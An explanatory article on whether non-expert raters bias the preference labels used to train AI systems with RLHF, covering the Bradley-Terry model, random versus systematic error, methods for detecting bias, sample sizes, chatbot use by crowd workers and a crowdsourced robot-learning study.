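# Do non-expert raters bias preference labels? Evidence from user studies

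## What is a preference label, and when is an error in one systematic?

Developers train many AI systems on human choices between two outputs. For example, a person watches two short clips of a simulated robot, or reads two chatbot answers to the same request, and picks the better one. The recorded choice is a *preference label*, and the person is a *rater* (also called an annotator, labeller or teacher). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system to produce outputs that a model of these preferences scores highly.

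Raters sometimes pick the worse output. Learning algorithms usually treat these mistakes as random noise, which averages out with enough data. But many non-experts may err in the same direction on the same kinds of pair, and more data won't remove that systematic error. User studies can measure whether errors are random or systematic by having people judge selected comparisons. Whether a systematic error does damage depends on how the algorithm uses the labels.

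### From choices to a trained system

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) describes how a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, learned to do backflips, which are hard to score with a hand-written rule. The robot's control program, or policy, starts with roughly random movements. Software cuts its behaviour into clips of one or two seconds, called trajectory segments, and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the pair is discarded. A neural network called the *reward model* then learns to score every moment of behaviour so that the scores in a preferred clip add up to more than those in the rejected one. Meanwhile, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise the predicted score, and the new behaviour supplies new clips. Hopper learned to flip,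 land upright and repeat from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

The researchers labelled the backflips themselves. For most of their standard robot tasks, they used contractors, who read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then spent an average of three to five seconds on each pair.

The best-known early case for chatbots is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built from OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers for each of a second set of prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each one yielded between 6 and 36 preference labels. The team trained a reward model on these labels to score an answer to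 a prompt with a single number. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the chatbot's scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to plain GPT-3's even when the InstructGPT model was more than a hundred times smaller.

Collection methods have multiplied since. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales that force a choice. In *Lecture 8* of an accompanying course, Lambert says that almost everyone reduces these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which removes most of the detail. The chosen answer need not be a good one. If both answers are false and a rater picks the less false one, the label is correct.

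### What the Bradley-Terry model assumes about mistakes

Choices become scores through a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(A) for the score of output A. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is then

P(A ≻ B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time. For a robot clip, r(A) is the sum of the scores of its moments.

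Training picks the scores that make the recorded labels least surprising, as measured by the cross-entropy loss:

loss = − Σ [ μ(A) log P(A ≻ B) + μ(B) log P(B ≻ A) ].

The sum runs over all labelled pairs. The weight μ(A) is 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if the rater chose B; for a tie, A and B each get a weight of one half. In the example above, a label for A adds 0.31 to the loss and a label for B adds 1.31. An unexpected label therefore affects the scores more than an expected one, and the algorithm cannot distinguish a careless rater from a wrong score.

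Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out the assumptions about raters that this formula requires. Every answer has a fixed true value. Each rater perceives that value plus a personal deviation, and picks the answer that looks better. For every pair, the difference between the two deviations is drawn independently from the same bell-shaped curve, the standard logistic distribution. Sun and colleagues call the deviation a "bias", but it is noise in the ordinary sense, because it is redrawn at random for each pair and centred on zero.

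The Bradley-Terry model allows for mistakes, but it assumes that their probability depends only on the gap in quality between the two outputs and falls as the gap widens. Raters pick the worse output 27% of the time when the gap is 1 and about 5% of the time when it is 3. Christiano and colleagues found even this too generous to raters, because people sometimes make mistakes however obvious the answer is. They added a 10% chance, the same for every pair, that the rater answers at random, so 5% of labels are wrong even on the easiest pairs.

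A rater who favours the longer answer, or whichever answer comes first on the screen, fits neither allowance, but the formula still produces scores from that rater's labels. If people choose A over B three times in four, A's fitted score is 1.1 higher than B's, whether A is better or merely longer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticise the whole family of models to which Bradley-Terry belongs for this. They argue that reading a 75% choice rate as a mild preference is often reasonable, but that such models cannot separate a mild preference from variation that follows surface wording or presentation order. They think the standard reading holds when raters share an understanding of the question, have stable views about it, and answer through an interface that does not distort them.

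### Random and systematic error

A definition that covers both kinds of mistake comes from Li, Kethireddy and Das (January 2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Let N(A, B) be the chance that a rater flips the correct label, given the pair. If P* stands for the choices of an ideal rater, the actual rater's choices follow

P(A ≻ B) = P*(A ≻ B) · (1 − N) + P*(B ≻ A) · N.

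When N is constant, the error is *random*, meaning that a flip is equally likely whatever the rater is looking at. When N varies with features of the pair, such as the similarity of two clips or the length of two answers, the error is *systematic*. It is also systematic when N varies with the rater or the setting, such as with fatigue or screen position. Systematic error is the sense of "bias" that matters for preference labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the same equation for chatbot data and calls the assumption that errors are unrelated to content "ungrounded".

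Constant error is the benign case. If N = c, the equation becomes P = c + (1 − 2c) · P*, so P still rises whenever P* does, as long as c is below one half. The better output still wins more often than it loses, but by a smaller margin. Sun and colleagues point out that a reward model only needs to get the order of outputs right, since later stages use it to find the better ones. Random error therefore wastes labels without teaching the model the wrong order. If N rises above one half on pairs with a clear right answer, the order of those outputs is reversed.

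Suppose raters err on 30% of pairs on average, and a developer asks five people about each pair and takes the majority. If errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, the majority is wrong only when three or more of the five err, which happens 16% of the time. The average error rate is also 30% if half the pairs carry a misleading cue, such as a confident tone in the worse answer, that leads each rater to err 60% of the time, and raters make no errors on the other half. The majority of five is then wrong on 68% of the misleading pairs, or 34% of all pairs, which is worse than the 30% error rate of a single rater.

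| Raters per pair | Wrong, equal error everywhere | Wrong on misleading pairs | Wrong on all pairs, with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| 5 | 16% | 68% | 34% |
| 25 | 2% | 85% | 42% |

As panels grow, the error under equal rates approaches zero, but the error under the cue approaches 50% because every misleading pair ends up with the wrong label.

Variation in N is not always this harmful. If raters erred on 45% of hard pairs and 15% of easy ones, the average would again be 30%. A majority of five would be wrong 22% of the time, and larger panels would still bring that rate towards zero, because raters err less than half the time on every pair. The Bradley-Terry model already includes this mild variation, since its errors are concentrated on pairs whose options are close in quality. Variation becomes more harmful when a cue leads most raters to make the same error.

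*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) provides a real example of such a vote, with labellers comparing summaries of online posts. Single labellers agreed with the researchers' own choices 72% of the time, and the majority of three labellers agreed 77% of the time. If the researchers were always right and labellers erred independently at one constant rate, three votes should have reached 81%. The shortfall is probably due to random error in the researchers' own labels, since they agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Once their labels are treated as noisy too, the same assumption about errors predicts about 78%. The figures therefore fit random error quite well, but they would fit equally well if labellers and researchers shared a bias, because a mistake that everyone makes counts as agreement.

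Most projects do not take a vote among raters on each comparison. The summary project usually collected one label per comparison so that it could cover more of them. The reward model still does some averaging, because it trains on thousands of pairs and generalizes across similar ones, so random errors on those pairs offset one another. But an error tied to a feature the pairs share does not cancel out, and the model learns it as if it were a real preference.

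*Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) demonstrated this for ordinary category labels. The study simulated 3,000 items with known correct labels, corrupted the labels the way a human coder might, and trained a neural network on two thirds of the result. When the errors were random, the network learned to ignore them and scored higher against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones. When the simulated coder overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, so testing it on the same coder's remaining labels overstated its accuracy. The study involved no human raters or pairwise choices, but reward models are also classifiers, and developers usually test them on labels from the same kind of rater that supplied the training labels. Ouyang and colleagues report that their reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labellers whose data was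 used in training and 69.6% of the choices of other labellers. Any bias common to both groups would raise both percentages.

The discussion so far assumes that a correct label exists. In a robot simulator, researchers can define it by a known reward function, but a "wrong" label is then only one that disagrees with that function. In the driving game Enduro, raters for Christiano and colleagues tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars, which is not how the game keeps score, and the agent trained on their labels beat one trained on the game's score. For chatbot answers, the correct label has to come from an expert, a checkable fact or an agreed rule, and some labels that disagree with it will reflect differences of taste rather than errors.

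### What simulated raters leave out

Much research on preference errors uses a *synthetic labeller*, a program that labels pairs using a known reward function and makes some errors by design. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for robot learning from preferences, includes both random and systematic errors. One of its labellers flips labels with a fixed probability, so N is constant. Another gives more weight to the end of a clip, so its errors depend on when in the clip the good behaviour happens.

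Li and colleagues build more elaborate versions, motivated by pairs that a person could plausibly mislabel, such as two clips that look almost identical or that differ only in a detail as small as a half-hidden football. In one example, N equals 1 divided by the squared distance between the clips, capped at 1. In another, N is exactly 1 whenever the reward model predicts nearly equal totals for both clips. These programs are wrong every time on such pairs, whereas a person who couldn't tell the clips apart would guess and be wrong half the time.

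The flip model of Xu and colleagues has the opposite gap. It estimates N for each pair of chatbot answers from their length, how predictable the text is to a language model, and how far apart the current model scores them. Each of these enters as an average over the two answers and an absolute difference, so swapping the answers does not change the estimate. The model can therefore represent that long answers are hard to compare, but not that raters favour the longer one, because N would then have to be higher when the worse answer is longer.

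### Three senses of "non-expert"

Papers use the word for at least three different lacks, and a rater can have one without the others.

- **No subject knowledge.** The rater cannot check the content, as when a layperson compares two answers about drug doses.
- **No labelling practice.** The rater has not done this kind of comparison before and has had no feedback on it.
- **No knowledge of how the learner uses labels.** The rater does not know, for example, that the algorithm will treat a choice between two clips as a statement about the total reward in each.

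By non-expert feedback, Christiano and colleagues mean feedback from contractors unfamiliar with the simulated environments and, mainly, with the algorithm. The InstructGPT labellers had passed a screening test, gone through onboarding and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. They were practised, but this process did not teach them the subjects of customers' prompts. Labellers on the summary project got more practice through paid training, with immediate feedback on some comparisons, and the team dismissed the weakest performers. According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular language models, though outsiders do not know how much of the latest models' data comes from people rather than other AI systems. Labelling practice is thus common. A *non-expert rater*, in the sense that matters for bias, is someone without training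 in the subject or in how the algorithm will use the labels, however many pairs they have judged.

Li and colleagues represent the "non-expert teacher" with the equation containing N, and a program generates every scripted mistake. Their simulations suggest that patterned errors can be harder for existing algorithms to filter out than random ones. They leave the question of how often non-expert people make patterned errors to future user studies.

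## How can a study tell bias from random error?

An error rate alone does not show whether raters are biased. If non-experts mislabel 27% of pairs, the mistakes could be spread randomly across pairs or fall mostly on pairs where the worse answer is longer. To tell the difference, a user study has to compare error rates across types of pairs, raters or settings, or check whether the mistakes tend to go in one direction. Some studies check labels against a standard of correctness. Others change something that should not affect the labels and see whether the labels change, which does not require a standard.

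### Checking labels against a standard

The most direct design uses pairs for which the researchers already know the better option. When crowd workers judge simulated walking robots, for example, the better option is the one that scores higher on a known reward function. For chatbot answers, it may be the one that gets a date or a sum right. The researchers can then estimate N, the chance of a flipped label, separately for each kind of pair.

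To tell bias from random error, a study has to compare pairs with the same gap in quality, because random error is more common on close pairs. The Bradley-Terry model predicts a 27% error rate at a score gap of 1. Suppose raters err on 15% of these pairs when the better answer is longer and on 39% when it is shorter. If each case makes up half the set, the overall error rate matches the predicted 27%, even though length affects the labels.

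A study measures error as disagreement with a standard, but every available standard can itself be wrong. In the driving game Enduro, labels that departed from the official score produced the better agent. Checkable facts are a safer standard, but they only establish whether an answer is accurate on those points, and an answer with one wrong date may still be more useful than the alternative.

When there is no answer key, researchers often use expert labels instead. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) describe these "gold labels" as a stand-in for a truth that may be unknown or disputed. Their paper, *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on labelling quality and included interviews with ten researchers who had worked on labelling teams.

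Expert mistakes can make a rater look less accurate or more accurate than they are. If an expert is wrong on 10% of pairs and a rater on 20%, independently, the two disagree on 26%, which overstates the rater's error rate. If the expert's mistakes all fall on pairs that the rater also gets wrong, they disagree on only 10%, and half of the rater's errors go unnoticed.

Low agreement with experts isn't evidence of bias either. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 US crowd workers sorted texts into the categories of published political science papers. They consistently agreed less with the other human coders than those coders agreed with each other. Either carelessness or a shared misreading of the categories would produce that gap. Telling the two apart requires checking whether the crowd leans towards particular answers when it disagrees with the other coders.

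Some mismatches are not the rater's fault. Harvey and colleagues use "error" only for cases where a rater did not follow the instructions. Mismatches can also occur because the instructions are ambiguous, the material doesn't contain enough information to decide, the answer depends on personal values, or the label comes from the wrong kind of rater, such as a chatbot when the researchers wanted human preferences. A study that counts all of these as rater error will overstate how often raters make mistakes.

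### Tests that need no answer key

In a controlled pair, researchers change one feature of an answer, such as its length, and leave the rest alone. If length does not matter to raters, each version should win about half the time, so researchers can test for an effect of length without knowing which version is better.

Naturally occurring answers rarely differ in only one way. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of negative texts that also contain more typos, so that a dislike of typos looks like a dislike of negativity. Researchers can ask a language model to rewrite each text with only the target feature changed, but the model changes other things too, and tends to fix typos, for instance. *RATE* therefore has the model rewrite each text twice, first to switch the feature and then to switch it back, and compares the two rewrites. Both have the typos fixed, so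 this side effect cancels out of the comparison.

One test of the double-rewrite method added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should not affect the score. Comparing average scores suggested that it did, as did comparing originals with single rewrites, but the double rewrite gave an effect near zero. The method assumes that a rewrite's side effects are the same whether it adds or removes the feature, and that they add to the score independently of the feature. The experiments scored text with reward models and a sentiment classifier, so they do not show that these assumptions hold for human raters.

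*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the same double rewriting to make 100 pairs of answers for each of five features, such as length and jargon. Three people judged each pair. For most features, they were recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. The paper's example of a "longer" answer shows how hard it is to isolate a feature. The short version says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds jogging, cycling, a 30-minute daily minimum and cortisol, so it is also more specific and more technical.

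Isolating a feature can change its effect as well. In a sample of existing training data, people had picked the structured answer (one with a list, for example) 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. In the controlled pairs, the link between structure and human choice was substantially stronger, while the link between jargon and human choice was weaker. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters notice a feature more when little else differs. Controlled pairs can therefore show that a feature affects labels, but not how much it affects them in ordinary data. They also cannot show that the preference is a mistake, since someone may reasonably prefer lists because they are easier to read.

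Regression starts from ordinary labels and tries to separate the features afterwards. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, ran a website where visitors asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous chatbots and voted. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. But the better chatbots may simply write longer answers, so the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model with extra terms for style:

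P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + γ·z)

Here r is the rating of the chatbot that wrote the answer, up to a scaling factor. The vector z holds the differences between the two answers in length, list items, headers and bold text, and γ holds the weight voters put on each difference. For two equally rated chatbots, an answer one standard deviation longer, with the same formatting, would win an estimated 54% of votes. The 95% interval (49% to 59%) includes 50%, so length alone may have no effect. In a second round of voting, after the chatbots had been trained further, the estimate was 60% (95% interval 56% to 64%).

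The adjustment lowers the raw 72% considerably, but the adjusted figure still doesn't measure bias alone. Regression can adjust only for what the researchers measured, and the rating r applies to the chatbot as a whole rather than to each answer. If a chatbot writes more when it has more to say, its longer answers are better than its shorter ones, and the regression attributes that difference to length.

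Reordering is simpler because the content stays the same. If A beats B 70% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, A wins 60% on average, which reflects the answers. Whichever answer comes first also wins 60% on average, which reflects the order. *AgentLens* (2026) applies this arithmetic to machine judges, where half the difference between the results from the two orders gives the preference and half their sum gives the position effect. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) notes that a design with a single order cannot identify the position effect.

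Many studies randomise the order of the responses instead of showing each pair in both orders. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) analysed a large dataset in which people picked the second response almost exactly 50% of the time. Three language models judging the same pairs favoured the second response, one of them more than 60% of the time. So the people had no position bias on average, but individuals could still lean in opposite directions. Detecting that would require repeated measurements on the same person.

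Researchers can also repeat an identical pair later, or reword it. If a rater's answers change with no pattern, the changes are random error, but a predictable shift means the rater has responded to the wording or the order. Few studies report this check, though it takes little extra work. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 papers on language processing that found only 56 reporting whether raters agreed with their own earlier labels. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will still pass every consistency test, even if the researchers meant something else.

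Researchers can test whether instructions or information affect labels by randomly assigning raters to receive different versions and having them all label the same kind of pairs. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showing some people a video of a car driving safely and others a video of it crashing. Because assignment was random, a difference in labels larger than chance would produce must come from the videos. The experiment cannot show which group labelled correctly, because the people who saw the crash may have been better informed.

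### Agreement and Fleiss' kappa

Many studies report none of these tests and rely on agreement between raters. A common measure is Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. For a comparison that n people judged, with a of them choosing A and b choosing B, the share of rater pairs who agree is

P = [a(a − 1) + b(b − 1)] / [n(n − 1)].

Averaging P over all comparisons gives the observed agreement, P̄. If a fraction p of all labels are A, raters who answered at random in those proportions would agree with probability Pₑ = p² + (1 − p)². Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved:

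κ = (P̄ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It can look low even when majorities are fairly clear. If five people split four to one on every comparison, and A and B each receive half of all labels, then observed agreement (P̄) is 0.6, chance agreement (Pₑ) is 0.5 and kappa is 0.2.

Kappa measures agreement between raters, not whether their labels are correct. In one hypothetical group, each person has an independent 20% chance of error on every pair. They would agree on 68% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.36, yet the majority vote of five raters would be right on 94% of pairs. In a second group, everyone always picks the longer answer, which is the worse one half the time. Kappa would be 1, but only half the labels would be correct. Harvey and colleagues found that most of the people they interviewed tried to reach high agreement. Several acknowledged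 that high agreement does not imply correct labels, but felt they needed it for others to accept their data.

Kappa also depends on how researchers name the options. Suppose each rater picks the longer answer 90% of the time, independently, and ignores everything else. Any two raters then agree on 82% of comparisons. If the options are named A and B at random, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64, which many researchers would consider good. If they are named "longer" and "shorter", chance agreement is also 82% and kappa is 0. Calculating kappa both ways tests whether agreement comes from length alone.

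Careful raters can also get a low kappa when one category is much more common than the other. For *BAIT* (2026), a dataset on news articles, two people judged whether each of 50 articles appealed to the reader's wish to follow the crowd. They agreed on 45 articles. But one person said yes to only three articles and the other to only four, so chance alone would have produced 87% agreement, and the two-rater version of kappa was 0.23.

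### How many labels a study needs

Small biases take a lot of data to find. Suppose researchers show raters controlled pairs and want to detect a 55 to 45 tilt towards the longer answer. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no tilt, and want an 80% chance ("80% power") of detecting the tilt if it exists. The number of independent comparisons they need is

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)]² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 780.

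The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The calculation assumes that every comparison is independent, as if each came from a different person. In practice, one person labels many pairs, and someone who likes long answers will tend to choose them repeatedly. If each rater labels m pairs and the correlation between a rater's choices is ρ, the required number of comparisons is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 pairs per rater and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 1.95, so the study needs about 1,530 comparisons.

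| Tilt to detect | Independent comparisons | With 20 per rater, correlation 0.05 | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 190 | 380 | 19 |
| 55 to 45 | 780 | 1,530 | 77 |
| 52 to 48 | 4,900 | 9,560 | 480 |

Each additional label from the same rater adds less information. At this correlation, 20 labels from one rater are worth about 10 independent ones, 100 are worth about 17, and no number is worth more than 20. Reusing pairs causes a similar problem, since 1,530 labels on 30 pairs mostly describe those 30 pairs. An experiment needs about 1,560 independent comparisons in each of two groups to distinguish a group that picks the longer answer 55% of the time from one that picks it 50% of the time.

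By this standard, many studies can detect only large biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues, for example, had 100 pairs per feature and one majority verdict on each. Even with no ties, that gives 80% power only if the bias splits the verdicts about 64 to 36 or more unevenly. A null result from a sample that size doesn't rule out a bias large enough to matter in training. The first-round length estimate in *RSI Arena* doesn't rule one out either, because its interval includes both no effect and an effect nearly as large as the second-round estimate.

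### Choices that create or hide a bias

Removing careless participants can change a study's result, even when researchers have good reasons to do it. Ghafouri and colleagues found that in a dataset of harm ratings, dropping the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, because those raters also tended to see less harm. These were ratings of single prompts, not pairwise choices, but the same could happen with preference labels if careless raters tend to hold different opinions from other raters.

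In the driving experiment, attention checks reduced the sample from 259 participants to 146, and the researchers then removed eight more at random to make the groups equal. They also analysed only answers given with extreme confidence, arguing that low confidence on such platforms often means rushed work. That may be true, but the videos could have affected how confident people felt, in which case the people and answers left in each group would not be comparable, despite random assignment. If the suspected bias is towards a persuasive style, a confidence filter may also keep the raters most influenced by it, since they may be the most confident. It is safer to set the exclusion rules before collecting data and to report the result with and without the exclusions.

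Attention checks can identify raters who don't read the answers, but they do little to detect bias. Huang and colleagues included battles in which one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of these 102 checks. This is good evidence that people read the answers, but a careful reader with a strong liking for bullet points would also pass.

Forcing raters to choose can produce a lopsided result even when most of them see no difference between the answers. Suppose 60 of 100 raters see no difference and the other 40 split evenly. If the form allows ties, the result is 20 to 20 with 60 ties. If it doesn't, the 60 must pick an answer, and if 45 of them pick the longer one, the result is 65 to 35. The length effect is real, but it describes how people break ties, not what they value. Dropping ties afterwards has a similar but milder effect. The 72% for longer answers in *RSI Arena* excludes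 288 votes for "tie" or "both are bad", and counting each as half a win for each side would lower it to about 67%.

The choice of pairs matters just as much. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people put more weight on length in conversations about controversial topics or values, and when prompts were longer, so there is no single "length bias" to measure. Bharadwaj and colleagues took many of their prompts from real chatbot conversations but kept only single-sentence questions in English, so their estimates may not carry over to long technical requests.

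### Raters who ask a language model

Some crowd workers have a chatbot do their task. Data that should describe people then includes labels that reflect a language model's biases, such as a tendency to choose the second answer.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) gives the best recent estimate of how often online workers use AI to complete studies. The researchers matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to the times when those workers were completing studies. ChatGPT had helped with 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1.0%, and the rate did not detectably rise between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a submission at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The 1.0% figure could be too low, since most of these workers also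 used other AI services that the researchers could not see. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly.

Other estimates are higher, partly because they count people instead of submissions and concentrate on written answers:

- For *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, researchers logged the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants in 2025. About 9% had pasted text or typed far too little to have written their answers.
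- In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a check for copying and pasting flagged 8% of participants in an ordinary Prolific survey.
- One laboratory reported signs of chatbot use in up to 45% of submissions, according to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025).

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) found that 44% of surveyed researchers had noticed such use in their data. This often-quoted figure is a share of researchers, not a contamination rate. The source of participants matters too. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth.

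Most detection methods look for pasted text, missing keystrokes or chatbot-like phrasing, so they are not much use for a preference label, which is a single click. Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector does not screen. Researchers can ask raters to explain their choices in writing and check the explanations, but a rater may write the explanation unaided and still copy the choice.

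*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect raters who copy a language model, using the labels they submit. The researchers have a language model label the same pairs and group the pairs by its answer. Within the group where the model chose A, they measure how often a rater agrees with a second rater on the same pair, then subtract how often the first rater's label on one pair matches the second rater's label on a different pair. They do the same for the group where the model chose B. A rater who copies the model gives the same label throughout each group, so the two rates are equal and the score is about zero. A rater who reads the answers will agree with others more often on the same pair and score higher. The method works best when the researchers' model resembles the one the raters copied. Because the score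 rewards agreement, raters who share a human bias will also score well.

Suppose, as a worst case, that people have no length bias and every chatbot-made label favours the longer answer. If 1% of labels come from chatbots, the longer answer wins 50.5% of the time, which hardly any study could detect. If 9% do, it wins 54.5%, close to the tilt in the sample-size example. So at the rate Sehgal and colleagues observed, contamination is too small to explain most reported biases, though a small study could by chance recruit several of the heaviest chatbot users.

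### A checklist for reading a study

1. Did people make pairwise choices, or did they rate single items? Did people take part at all, or did a program make the labels?
2. What is the standard for an error, and how often is that standard itself wrong or disputed?
3. Do the mistakes depend on a feature of the pair, the rater or the setting once the gap in quality is held fixed? Do they lean one way?
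4. If the researchers changed one feature, what else changed with it? If they used regression, what did they fail to measure?
5. Did they randomise or reverse the order of the options?
6. Do the error bars allow for the fact that each rater labelled many pairs, and that many raters may have labelled the same ones?
7. If the study found no bias, how large a bias could it have missed?
8. How many participants and answers did the researchers remove, when did they choose the rules, and does the result survive without them?
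9. Could raters declare a tie, and what happened to the ties?
10. Who were the raters, where did the pairs come from, and do both resemble the data used to train real systems?
11. What did the researchers do to prevent or detect chatbot use, and would it work on a click?

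## Do people judging robot behaviour err in a pattern?

In a robot simulator, the reward function is known, so researchers can check whether a rater picked the clip with the higher total reward (its partial return). Raters' disagreements with the reward function follow patterns. They disagree with it more when two clips are similar, and in some tasks they favour things it ignores, such as survival or graceful movement. These disagreements may not be mistakes, and experts might not avoid them.

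### Fifty raters per pair

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed test, reported in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They recruited 2,033 people from 46 countries through a crowdsourcing platform to judge clips of a simulated two-legged robot learning to stand, walk or run.

The robot first explored for 10,000 steps without a goal. The researchers then took 200 pairs of clips and had 50 people judge each pair. Raters could choose a clip, call the two equal, or say they could not tell. The researchers used the majority answer as the label and discarded pairs for which the majority could not tell. They trained a reward model on 100 of the labelled pairs, the robot trained for 20,000 steps, and the next round began with 200 new pairs. Labelling stopped after ten rounds, at step 190,000, but the robot kept training until step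 500,000. Other robots were trained the same way, but with a synthetic labeller that always picked the clip with the higher total reward.

The table gives normalised returns, which compare each robot with one trained directly on the true reward for the same number of steps. A score of 1 means the two did equally well.

| Task | Crowd label matches synthetic label, first round | Return after one round (crowd / synthetic) | Return up to step 190,000 (crowd / synthetic) | Return after step 190,000 (crowd / synthetic) |
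|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

Robots trained on the crowd's labels did better after one round, about equally well over the whole labelling period, and worse afterwards. The gap was largest for standing, where the crowd-trained robots stayed at about 0.6 while the others rose to 0.96. A robot trained on the true reward had probably also learned little after one round, so the early score of 1.01 does not mean that the crowd-trained robot could run. Each figure averages ten training runs that drew their crowd labels from the same pool, so the spread between runs does not show how much results would vary with a different crowd.

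### Disagreement in the first round

All three tasks used the same first-round clips. The crowd could not judge 27 of the 200 pairs. On the other 173, its labels matched the synthetic labels 75% of the time when the question was about walking, but only 58% when it was about running. This difference is not yet evidence of bias, because the clips may have differed less in running reward than in walking reward, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts more errors on close pairs.

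Independent errors cannot explain so many mismatches. Raters agreed only slightly, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.1. If there were only two options, raters with a 34% chance of error on every pair would produce that kappa, but a majority of 50 such raters would still be right about 99% of the time.

More likely, many pairs had no visible winner. Raters reached moderate agreement on only about 30 pairs per task. If the crowd had matched the reward on those 30 and on half of the remaining 143, it would have scored 59%, roughly its result for running. It did better on standing and walking. Ties lowered the crowd's scores on all three tasks, because the synthetic labeller never declared a tie and so every tie from the crowd counted as a mismatch.

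Despite the mismatches, the crowd's labels trained the robot better than the synthetic ones at this stage. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to the pairs that the crowd marked as ties. The synthetic labeller picks a winner even when two robots are flailing almost equally badly, so the reward model may learn distinctions that do not matter. Simulations in *B-Pref* support this explanation. On a four-legged robot, a program that declared ties between clips with similar totals did better than a perfect labeller, as did one that skipped pairs in which both clips scored badly. Metcalf and colleagues did not retrain their robots without the crowd's ties, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

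### Why did the robots fall behind as raters agreed more?

Agreement (kappa) rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. The crowd-trained robots fell behind soon afterwards, even though higher agreement is normally a sign of better labels.

Raters may have shared a standard that differed from the reward. The standing task fits this explanation best. Its crowd and synthetic labels matched least over the ten rounds, yet by the eighth round raters agreed strongly with each other on most of its pairs, and its robots ended furthest behind. However, the match for standing rose slightly towards the end, which fits less well. Walking had the highest match of the three tasks, but its match dropped in the last two rounds, about when the robots began to fall behind.

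If raters share a standard, it could be a bias or it could come from their instructions. For walking, Metcalf and colleagues, reusing the wording of Christiano and colleagues, told raters to look first at whether the joint where the robot's limbs meet moved to the right, and to consider its height only if the clips were roughly tied. A reward function that combines speed and posture will sometimes score a slower, more upright robot higher, and a rater who follows these instructions will then disagree with it. The crowd-trained "walking" robot ran, with both feet leaving the ground, which is unsurprising if raters mainly rewarded movement to the right.

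Christiano and colleagues removed one such conflict from their own robot tasks by deleting the reward functions' penalty for large torques (turning forces at the joints), because people cannot see torques in a video. Metcalf and colleagues do not report a similar comparison of their instructions with the reward, so we cannot tell from their data whether the raters were biased or did not know all the rules. Giving a second group of raters the reward's criteria in plain words would help to separate these explanations.

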